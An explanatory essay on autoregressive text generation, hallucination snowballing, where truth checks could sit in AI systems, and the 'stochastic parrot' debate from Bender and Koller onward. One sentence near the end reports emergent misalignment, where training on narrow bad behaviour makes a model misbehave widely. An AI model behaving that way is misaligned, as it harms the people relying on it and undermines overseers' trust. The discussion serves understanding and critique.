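# Whether language models check what they write, and the stochastic parrot account of text generation

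## How a language model writes and where a check could come

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Such networks write the answers of chatbots like ChatGPT. The company that runs a chatbot adds standing instructions, filters and often tools such as web search to the model. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) distinguish the model from the products built on it in *Language Models*, a guide for general readers. The distinction matters here because a product may contain a step that its model lacks.

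People often claim both that no step tests whether a language model's text is true before it reaches the reader, and that the text is stitched together from patterns in training data without reference to meaning. Rehak (2025) makes both claims in a single paragraph of *AI Narrative Breakdown*, writing that truth and accuracy are "not relevant criteria for the responses" and that a fitting analogy for the model is a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Both claims are about how the text is produced, so this section starts with the mechanism.

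### One token at a time

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The network takes all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop stops when the program picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. Most language models work this way, which is called autoregressive generation. The exception is diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once and refine them.

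The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Suppose each name is one token, and a full stop has probability 0.5 after any of them. Then the continuation "Canberra." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and "Sydney." has 0.15. Each product is the probability of a particular wording, and it shrinks with every token. A 500-token answer in which every token had probability 0.9 would have a probability of about 10⁻²³, however accurate it was.

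The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, here Canberra. Greedy text tends to be repetitive, so most systems instead sample a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Over a hundred runs of the example, sampling would give Canberra about sixty times and Sydney about thirty.

A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the network's score for token *i*, then

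$$P_T(i)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. At *T* = 0.5 Canberra rises to 0.78 and Sydney falls to 0.20, while at *T* = 2 they are 0.47 and 0.33. Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities but never changes the candidates' order. If training had left Sydney at 0.6 and Canberra at 0.3, a low temperature would make the model give the wrong answer more often. Some recent models, including GPT-5, no longer let users change the temperature.

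Something like the invented case occurs in real models. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave short trivia questions to nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters and examined the token probabilities at the point where the answer began. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, the tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. This share grew with model size. In one case, the right answer was "Saint Basil's Cathedral", and its possible first tokens had a combined probability of about 0.5. But that probability was split among several tokens ("Saint" 0.244, "C" 0.131, "St" 0.115), so the token "Mos", at 0.312, was more likely than any of them.

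In roughly four-fifths of the cases in the headline range, the first token was right and the text went wrong after it. These cases are ambiguous. When the model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", for example, the probability on "Adam" may have been for the singer's name from the start. The unambiguous cases, where the model favoured a token that could not begin the right answer, made up about 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

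### A wrong token stays in the text

In each of the thirty runs that produced Sydney, the network's next input is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the text doesn't record that the name was drawn with probability 0.3. Every later probability depends on that sentence. A continuation about the harbour is now likely, and perhaps so is a false one about the parliament buildings there. A retraction ("Sydney, or rather Canberra") remains possible, since its tokens always have some probability, but basic generation cannot go back and delete text.

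Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested for this effect with 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that first answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it. GPT-4, for example, wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. When asked about such claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The researchers chose questions too hard to answer in a single step of computation, so their results show what can happen after a model is forced to guess, but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

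In a later experiment, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (*From Architecture to Output*, 2026) collected 111 answers from three instruction-tuned models. Each answer contained a wrong fact and at least one further claim built on it. When the researchers replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right on only 2 of the 111 items. So the stated fact did affect what followed, but the models had hardly any correct knowledge of these obscure questions for it to suppress. None of the original answers corrected itself, although the researchers had kept only answers that built on the error, which made that result more likely.

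### What training rewards

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to make each actual next token more probable, by minimising the sum of −log *P* over all the tokens. With the invented numbers, a training document that continues with "Canberra" adds 0.51 to this sum, and one that continues with "Sydney" adds 1.20. In both cases the adjustment raises the probability of whatever the document contains. As Sadi and colleagues point out, no term in the sum refers to truth. Pretraining makes true statements more probable than false ones to the extent that people write them down more often or more predictably.

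Post-training starts with more next-token prediction, on examples of instructions with good responses. In a common next step, human raters compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the model towards responses that this second network scores highly. The reward is predicted approval, so accuracy counts to the extent that raters notice and prefer it. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, get a further round of training in which an automatic grader rewards correct results.

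Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests which count only right answers reward unwarranted guessing. On such a test, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing Sydney would be worthwhile even at a probability of 0.3.

### Where a check could sit

The 2023 survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* sorted correction methods by whether they act during training, during generation, or after the output is complete. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses the same three groups. A finer division, into six places where a check could occur, is more useful for assessing the claim that nothing tests the text.

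A check during training changes the model but does not check the answers it later gives users. One example is the grader used to train a reasoning model. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes another, in which a model screens its own generated solutions before they enter the training data. Both checks end before the user asks a question, so they can make "Canberra" more probable but cannot catch the times when the model samples "Sydney".

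A check could also happen within the network's own computation, before the program picks a token. Yeom and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal values, just before the first token, whether the answer would be right. For instruction-tuned models, the classifiers scored between 0.61 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some information about correctness is therefore present that early. But an outside classifier can detect this information even if it doesn't affect what the model writes. To count as a check, it would have to influence the writing, for example by lowering the probability of a doubtful name or raising that of "I am not sure".

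When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer can depend on everything worked out before it. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, errors on the senator questions disappeared and errors on prime numbers fell to 10% or less. But when the model still made mistakes, its explanations usually still contained claims that it would reject when asked separately.

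The effect of a wrong reasoning step seems to depend on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in reasoning that had originally led to a correct answer and had the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. On the arithmetic, the model mostly reached the right answer without mentioning the error. It is hard to say how often a model explicitly catches a planted error, because the measured rate varied widely with the instructions given to the grading model, and human annotators found fewer real corrections than the main grading had.

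*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes the weakness to models' failure to notice their errors. In four open models, inserting text that expressed doubt turned the reasoning away from a wrong path, but the models seldom produced such text at the right moment themselves. Even with the error pointed out, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. The models were relatively small and instruction-tuned, such as Llama-3.1-8B, so the result may not carry over to larger models with long training in reasoning.

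In a second pass, a finished draft goes back into the same model, or into another one, with a request to find and fix mistakes. GPT-4's rejection of 87% of false claims in a fresh session offers only limited support for this approach, because Zhang and colleagues had already picked out each false claim and asked about it alone. A reviewing model has to find the false claims itself and leave the correct ones unchanged.

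An outside tool brings in something the network did not generate. The model writes a structured request, such as a web search or a program run, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the network reads next. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) uses this arrangement for checking in the strict sense, by instructing the model to submit its full draft to a small verifying program before giving a final answer. A search made before the draft only supplies material, and a further step has to compare the answer with it.

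The last place is a human reader: an editor, a programmer who runs the code, a user who looks up the capital of Australia.

"The output is not validated" can therefore be true of one place where a check could come and false of another, even within the same system or for the same sentence. When a chatbot with no tools answers "Sydney", no step has tested that answer, though its developers may have graded thousands of other geography answers during training. A coding assistant that runs its program before handing it over has tested the program, but probably not the paragraph explaining it. If a newspaper's fact-checker corrects a model's draft before it goes to print, the printed article has been checked, even though the draft had not been when the model produced it.

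### What a check may test

Checks also differ in what they test. A check may test whether a statement is true, whether a given source supports it, whether it agrees with the model's other answers, or whether it is formally correct, meaning that it obeys the rules of some format, language or calculus. A statement can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a user supplies a leaflet that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital and asks the model to name the capital in one word, while the same model, asked repeatedly without the leaflet, mostly answers Canberra. The answer "Sydney" would match the leaflet and the one-word format, but it would be false and would disagree with most of the model's other answers.

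| Answer | True | Supported by the leaflet | Agrees with the model's other answers | Meets the one-word format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sydney | no | yes | no | yes |
| Probably Canberra | yes | no | yes | no |

Researchers usually call support by a source faithfulness, and truth factuality or correctness. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over company documents, scores them separately because an answer can pass either one and fail the other. Sadi and colleagues produced the leaflet case on purpose. They planted false statements, Sydney as Australia's capital being one of their examples, in short texts and prompted models to answer only from the text. Every model of the usual attention-based design, above the very smallest, repeated the falsehood on at least 94.6% of items with the longer texts. Judged for support, those answers pass.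 Judged for truth, they fail. (The models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and had no post-training.)

Consistency is easy to test because the test requires no source or known answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong. Comparing them would have revealed an error. The same test would miss the error in a model that gave Sydney a probability of 0.95, since nearly every sample would agree.

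Machines can check formal correctness more reliably than anything else, but how useful that is depends on the subject. When a proof checker accepts a proof, it confirms that the theorem follows from the axioms, which is most of what people mean by "true" in mathematics. A program that passes its tests is correct on the cases the tests cover. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a format check can confirm that the answer is one word long, but not that it names the right city.

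## The stochastic parrot argument and the claims made in its name

The claim that language models produce text without reference to meaning is older than ChatGPT. It came out of a dispute over whether a system could learn what words mean from text alone. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone is not enough. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) Much of the later debate is about a thought experiment in their paper.

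### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and can never see the islands. In time it learns to predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words occur in similar contexts, and may treat them as roughly interchangeable. But it could not pick out a coconut or a rope from a set of objects, because it has never come across either one together with its name. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

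How long the deception lasts depends on what A talks about. Bender and Koller accept that O could keep up small talk about island life, because such messages mainly provide company and only need to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. O can't build one, since it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. But B used to praise the idea when A sent similarly worded messages, so O does the same. A may well be satisfied, in which case, according to Bender and Koller, she has supplied all the meaning in the exchange herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would notice the deception if she survived long enough.

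Bender and Koller conclude from the story that nothing connects O's word "coconut" to coconuts. They also predict that the missing connection will lead to failure when a task depends on the actual world. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, and got no usable advice. They also wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" correctly was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that has learned only from text. The prediction has failed. Language models now do such sums routinely, and chatbots readily suggest how to use sticks to fend off a bear.

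A defender could answer that O had read only two people's messages, while a modern model has read many survival guides. That is true, but it means the test can no longer detect meaning. If enough text lets a system without meaning advise A well, then good advice is no evidence of meaning, and bad advice may only show that the system had read too little. This doesn't refute the conclusion about reference, but we can no longer use that conclusion to predict what a model will get wrong.

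### The 2021 passage

The term "stochastic parrot" appeared a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"). Most of the paper is about the energy that ever larger models use, the prejudices in text from the internet, and the difficulty of documenting so much data. The paper defines a language model by its training task alone, so the term covers everything from the word-counting models of the 1980s to GPT-3.

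"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text has no intention to communicate behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". On its account, readers still find the text coherent because they assume that somebody meant it, as they do with any fluent language. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

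These sentences mix different kinds of claim. Researchers can examine a network to investigate whether it contains a model of the world, but whether it intends to communicate depends at least partly on what counts as an intention. In a sentence-by-sentence reading of the passage, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) finds the denial about the reader hardest to accept. Human ratings shape a chatbot's answers during post-training, so in his view the text comes from "an entire industry calibrating systems of text production to an imagined reader".

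Salvaggio also considers an easy rebuttal to the remark about training data, which is that much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener. He replies that the data preserve the form of those exchanges but not the intent behind them. The strength of this reply depends on Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation:

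$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Each pair (*e*, *i*) in *M* joins an expression to an intent that it can convey. The intents concern something outside language, such as the weather or a bear. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

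1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it.
2. Training supplies only form, so a language model sees members of *E* and never members of *I*.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot work out the relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The octopus thought experiment is mainly meant to make premise 3 plausible.

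Bender supported premise 1 with a short dialogue in a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026). One speaker, wondering whether to take an umbrella, asks if it is raining, and the other answers yes. The first says, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," and the second replies, "I didn't say that." By answering yes, the second speaker commits to the claim that it is raining. The first speaker worked out the advice about the umbrella by thinking about why the other person answered that way. Bender argues that people make meaning together this way even when they read a text by someone far away, so the meaning is not in the text for a model to find.

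Weil (2023), who profiled Bender for *New York* magazine, described her disagreement with Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, over how meaning comes about. Manning favours a broader notion of meaning, in which the contexts where a word occurs make up a good part of what it means. The umbrella dialogue is a fair objection to the view that contexts are all there is to meaning, but a much weaker objection to the view that they are part of it. If they are part of it, the phrase "without any reference to meaning" is too strong, even for a model that has no intentions.

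#### Borrowed reference

Another objection is that, although meaning connects words to things, each learner does not have to make the connection afresh. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). The words in the training text have a history of use that ties them to things. When O sends the word "coconut", the word may therefore refer to coconuts because A and B have used it that way.

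A real parrot's "coconut" also has such a history, but few people would say the bird is talking about coconuts. Putnam used "elm" as a member of a community and meant by it whatever other speakers meant. The objection works only if language models belong to a community in a similar way, which is close to what the dispute was about. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that a model's words refer to things, not that the model has the communicative intent in Bender and Koller's definition. The objection still weakens premise 3, because it shows that a speaker can have a word for a thing without having seen it.

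#### The structure of the world in text

Text also contains much information about how things are related. Suppose a learner has a table of the distances between Australian cities but no map. It can reconstruct the layout of the cities from the table alone, though the result may be rotated or mirrored. It can then answer questions that the table doesn't answer directly, such as which city is nearest the middle of the group. But it cannot point to Adelaide in the real world. More text would add more relations, such as the one between "east" and "sunrise", but these would also connect words to other words.

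So premise 3 is only partly right. A learner with only one side of the relation may be unable to connect its structure to the world, but it can recover much of that structure. Whether this counts as learning some meaning depends on the definition. By Bender and Koller's definition it does not, however detailed the structure becomes, but the structure may be all that matters to a user who wants to know which city is in the middle. The objection also applies to the 2021 passage, which denies that the text is based on any model of the world. A reconstructed layout of this kind would be such a model, at least in the ordinary technical sense.

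#### Images, tools and ratings

Premise 2 was a reasonable description of GPT-2, but many current models also train on images, which a separate part of the network converts into the same kind of internal values as text. Bender and Koller's argument, as stated, doesn't cover these models, because it concerns systems that learn from form alone. They allowed that other data could provide some access to meaning.

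*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied how a link between words and scenes develops. The researchers trained models on child-directed speech, with separate tokens for a thing in the surroundings and the spoken word for it. They measured how much more predictable the spoken word became when the matching thing was present. In transformers, the network design behind most language models, this gain at first followed how often the two tokens had occurred near each other in training, but later it grew in ways those counts did not explain. In LSTMs, an older design, the gain hardly grew, while its correlation with the counts kept rising.

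The study is evidence against the idea that such links only record which words occur together. It is weaker evidence about meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. In the child-directed speech, the "thing in the surroundings" was itself a token, so the researchers had supplied its connection to the world. They also ran a version with dialogue about images, where this objection is weaker. Their statistical test compared the gain with the logarithm of one count, so a more complicated surface statistic might have fitted better.

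A chatbot may be able to use a tool to look up whether a train has left the station. Salvaggio grants that this makes it more useful but doubts that it changes anything about meaning, since the model receives the train's status as more text. That seems right if meaning requires direct perception. But a person who reads the departure board also gets this information as text, and nobody concludes that the person doesn't know what a train is. The two cases differ because the person has other experience of trains, and premise 2 has to rest on that difference, not on the information arriving as text.

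### What Bender says the phrase means

In a May 2026 Medium article, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis. Critics often object that models write sentences nobody has written before, and she answers that "stochastic" already allows for novel remixes. She accepts that models trained on images paired with text may understand in a thin sense. She also points out that products contain parts other than the language model, so a product's success may not come from the model.

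Her co-author Mitchell made some of the same distinctions that year in a post titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. In a passage quoted by a reader under the LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell writes that language models "are not designed for verbatim playback of text". They "parrot smaller spans" according to how likely each is to follow the preceding text. Mitchell applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" to language models, not to the larger AI systems built around them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender similarly objects to a term that groups protein-structure prediction, chess programs and text generators as one technology.

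These clarifications answer some popular objections, such as that a chatbot can write a new poem or find a correct answer through web search. The description could still be wrong, depending on what "stochastic parrot" means. If it means only that a system learns to predict text and then produces it by sampling, it fits every model in the previous section that has had no further training. If it also means that the system works without reference to meaning, it is accurate only if the octopus argument succeeds. The 2021 claim that language models have no model of the world would be false of any network that turned out to have one.

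Bender put the point more strongly in a 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, where she told students that the only thing a language model learns is which characters are likely to come next. This correctly describes the training goal, but it doesn't follow that the network contains only facts about characters, because predicting text well may require representing what the text is about. Similarly, a student who trains only to predict the results of sums could memorise them or learn to add.

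In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie consider the metaphor apt for models that have only had pretraining but want to drop it for reasoning models, which can test and refine their own intermediate steps. They still think these models lack grounding and common sense. They object that the metaphor treats a difference in kind as a difference in ability, when "ontological determinations are not determinations about prowess". They also worry that people who picture a parrot will underestimate the models' capabilities and see less need for regulation. These are good reasons to be careful with the phrase in public, but they don't refute Bender's description, which could be true of a very capable system.

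### Seven claims under one name

By 2026 people were using "stochastic parrot" for many claims besides the original argument. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven of them and gives a verdict on each. The post's main complaint is that critics with incompatible views can all agree that models are "just stochastic parrots", and that a critic who loses the argument on one version can move to another without admitting it. The table lists the seven claims with the post's current verdicts, and the last column gives a separate assessment of whether evidence could settle each claim.

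| Version | Claim | Verdict in the post | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Models only follow transition statistics between tokens | Dead | Yes, once "transition statistics" has a definition |
| Optimization-artifact | Competence is brittle pattern-matching that collapses on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead | Yes, one type of task at a time |
| Unreasoning | The internal process is the wrong kind for reasoning | Ill or dead | Only if the critic names the process that reasoning requires |
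| Frozen | Models cannot really update their beliefs | Dead | Yes for behaviour, no for what counts as "really" |
| Teleological | Models have no goals of their own | Ill | Partly: persistent pursuit of an end is observable |
| Social-normative | Models cannot be accountable for what they write | Caged and unkillable | No, it concerns their status among people |
| Spiritual | Models lack a non-computational ingredient such as a soul | Unkillable | No |

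The classification is useful, but several verdicts go further than the evidence behind them.

The Markovian version is a good example. It fits n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting short sequences in a corpus:

$$P(t\mid c)=\frac{\text{number of times } c \text{ is followed by } t}{\text{number of times } c \text{ occurs}}$$

If the words "capital of Australia is" occurred 1,000 times and "Canberra" followed 600 times, the model would give Canberra a probability of 0.6. One such model of English, which *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* mentions, contained 1.8 trillion sequences. Modern networks don't work like this, and the post is right to reject the comparison. But its statement that they "are not Markovian" is wrong in the mathematical sense of the word. A process is a Markov chain if its next state depends only on its current one. A model that reads the last 1,000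 tokens meets this condition if those tokens together are treated as its state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ such states, and almost none of them has ever occurred in any text. The n-gram version of the argument fails because counting cannot supply probabilities for these states, so the network has to generalise.

It is also doubtful that anyone in the original group held that version. A commenter beneath the post notes that the 2021 paper treats the moves from n-grams to word vectors to transformers as big steps. The commenter reads the paper as making a weaker claim, that a model fresh from pretraining only predicts tokens from their context. That claim is correct, but it leaves open how the model makes its predictions.

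The post's history of the frozen version is muddled. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* lists GPT-3, the model that made in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) famous, and mentions "few-shot, one-shot or even zero-shot learning". Yet the post's author writes that the 2021 team could not have seen the evidence for in-context learning because it came out after their paper. The author also claims, based on one dissertation, that newer methods "seem to eliminate the problem entirely". A commenter who had skimmed the dissertation thought its main contributions were in synthetic training text and automated research, and suggested other papers on models that update their weights. It is easy to show that a model's answers change when the prompt contains new information. Whether this counts as revising a belief if the weights stay the same depends on the definition,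 so "dead" is the right verdict only on the behavioural claim.

For the two claims about reasoning and brittleness, the post appeals to research on models' internal representations and to their performance in mathematics. Expert-level work on research problems rules out the extreme view that models lose their competence whenever a problem is new. It doesn't show how well the same model handles an unfamiliar kind of task that has no automatic grader, which needs separate tests. Good results alone also can't refute a claim about how a model produces them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, holds that proper reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules. To test that view, researchers would have to look for such structures inside the network or find failures that their absence should cause. The post claims that interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally,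 has "killed many additional claims" about process, but the paragraph containing that statement doesn't identify the findings.

The post's verdict on goals is inconsistent, since the table lists the claim as ill while the text calls it clearly dead if it is empirical. The post's evidence includes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. This shows that a tendency can spread across situations, which is one sign of a goal but is also consistent with a change in style or persona.

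The post's author is most careful when discussing accountability. The 2021 paper warned that readers take model text to come from people "who have accountability for what is said". A court cannot fine a language model, however capable it becomes, although legislators could perhaps change the rules. As the author observes, this version of the argument concerns the social role of a reasoner and not the ability to reason. It therefore does not support the claim that models cannot get things right.

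The seven-way list has no separate entry for grounding, the connection between words and things outside language. A commenter also pointed this out, citing the catapult and the bear. The omission is serious because grounding was central to Bender and Koller's argument, and their claim about it began the dispute.

### The version that experiments test

To get predictions they can test, researchers usually work with a strong empirical version of the parrot claim, in which statistics about which words and phrases occur together in the training text are enough to explain a model's output. On this hypothesis, the model continues a prompt by matching its surface wording to similar wording in the training text. It should then do badly when the familiar continuation is wrong and finding the right one requires using the prompt's meaning.

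Some scholars do assert this version. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes text generation as "driven solely by data correlations", with no reference to a model of the world. It gives the example of a prompt about the first person to walk on the Moon, which it says a model completes with "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common completion in the training data. The example doesn't show that correlations alone produce the answer, because a system that matched phrases and a system that had stored a fact about Armstrong would both give his name.

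The broad statistics of prediction offer better support. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) draws together earlier findings that models' predictions depend on how frequent a word is, which words it tends to occur with and how similar it is in meaning to its context. The paper infers that simple heuristics could describe much of what language models do, and tests this on 1,314 snapshots of models taken during training. But most words in ordinary text are easy to predict from their neighbours, so a heuristic can do well on average and still fail on the words that require a calculation or a fact. Under the strong version, surface statistics are enough for those words too.

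That makes it vulnerable to a single well-designed counterexample, and experiments with invented languages have tried to provide one. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses such tasks to reject what it calls the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. Despite its title, the paper does not reject everything Bender means by the phrase. A model could follow an abstract rule that no surface pattern explains and still have no connection between its words and the world, much as a calculator adds correctly without knowing what is being counted. Bender's argument does not depend on the strong version and would not establish it. Even if an octopus with enough messages could never learn what a coconut is, it might learn much more than which words go together.

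## The case that nothing in generation tests for truth

The claim that nothing tests a language model's text for truth needs an argument separate from the one about form and meaning. A spreadsheet can test whether two columns add up to the same total without attaching any meaning to the figures, and a person who understands every word of a rumour may still pass it on unchecked. Several authors have based an argument for the claim on the mechanics of generation. Some papers also prove theorems about how often models must produce falsehoods, and these bear on the claim, though less directly than the papers' titles suggest.

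### The argument from indifference

Rehak argues that a language model learns how words relate to one another in its training texts and reproduces those relations when it generates text. On this account, the meaning of the words cannot matter to the system, so truth cannot be a criterion for its answers. Rehak adds that such a system can't lie, because lying requires knowing the truth, and that complaints about false output should go to the company that runs the system.

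Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) express the idea mathematically in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They treat an answer as a random path through a graph whose points are the vocabulary and whose arrows carry the model's probabilities. Temperature and similar settings change how the path explores the graph, but they add no constraint related to truth. They conclude that there is "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations", because both are drawn from the same distribution. On their view, a false statement is not a malfunction, and text is accurate when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when an outside mechanism forces them to.

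*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* compares generation with abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and settle on the battery. A mechanic would make the same guess and then test the battery. According to the paper, models produce candidate explanations but do not test them against reality. The paper acknowledges that other systems can add the test, and says this confirms its point.

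These authors share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. At each step, a program picks the next token using only the probabilities that the network supplies.
2. Training fits those probabilities to text that people have written, and its objective does not mention truth.
3. A true continuation and a false one with the same probability therefore get the same treatment.
4. A process tests for truth only if a candidate's truth can affect what happens to it, over and above its probability.
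5. So generation does not test for truth, and when its output is true, this is a coincidence.

### Bullshit, careless speech and Epistemia

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech without concern for truth, unlike lying, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the term to ChatGPT. They call speech "soft" bullshit if it is indifferent to truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead people about what he or she is doing. They think ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that whether it is hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions. They prefer the word to "hallucination", which suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and gets it wrong.

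*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* objects that this is a category error, because Frankfurt's account presupposes a speaker who can know things and care about them. The soft definition avoids part of the objection by requiring only a lack of concern for truth. But a printed railway timetable also lacks that concern, whether or not it is accurate, so we can't infer how often a model is right from its indifference in this minimal sense.

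Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, offers a more useful version of the accusation. She defines a model as bullshitting when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true. She argues that models can do this, but need not if they have suitable guardrails. Under her definition, the accusation depends on how a particular system works, so a developer could answer it by pointing to a checking step.

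In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry more about "careless speech", meaning small inaccuracies and oversimplifications in a confident tone, than about dramatic fabrications. They describe models as "incidental truth tellers", whose true answers are accidents of probability and human feedback. But they also list ways developers can optimise for truth, including training on authoritative sources and using long-term feedback from experts. They doubt that these methods are robust, partly because raters tend to reward good rhetoric. They may be right, but any accuracy these methods do produce is not incidental.

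Quattrociocchi and his colleagues are also concerned with readers, and use the term "Epistemia" for what happens when plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine returns several documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer, and the user may never see that the sources disagree. This could happen even with a very accurate chatbot, so Epistemia is not evidence about how often models err. They go further when they write that retrieval and tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". That is an empirical claim, and it would be false for any tool that raised accuracy as much as it raised readers' confidence.

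### Why a blind sampling rule can give accurate text

The argument moves from a fact about the sampling rule to a conclusion about the whole process. Consider a chess program whose last step plays the move with the highest score. That step knows nothing about chess, and it would treat a blunder and a winning move alike if their scores were equal. The program still plays well, because it searched through thousands of later positions to compute the scores. Likewise, the rule that picks tokens places no limit on what the network does to arrive at the probabilities. Premise 3 is true, but it leaves open whether true and false continuations usually get the same probability. (Studies of models' internal signals bear on that directly.)

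Premise 2 is correct that the pretraining objective has no term for truth, but the objective still rewards true predictions where the training text is usually right. Suppose the text contains "17 × 24 =" followed by the correct product. A network that gives 408 a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the training loss, while one that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred plausible numbers adds 4.6. Writers seldom get such products wrong, so a network that learns to multiply will predict better than one that doesn't. Where most writers repeat a misconception, a network lowers its loss by predicting the misconception.

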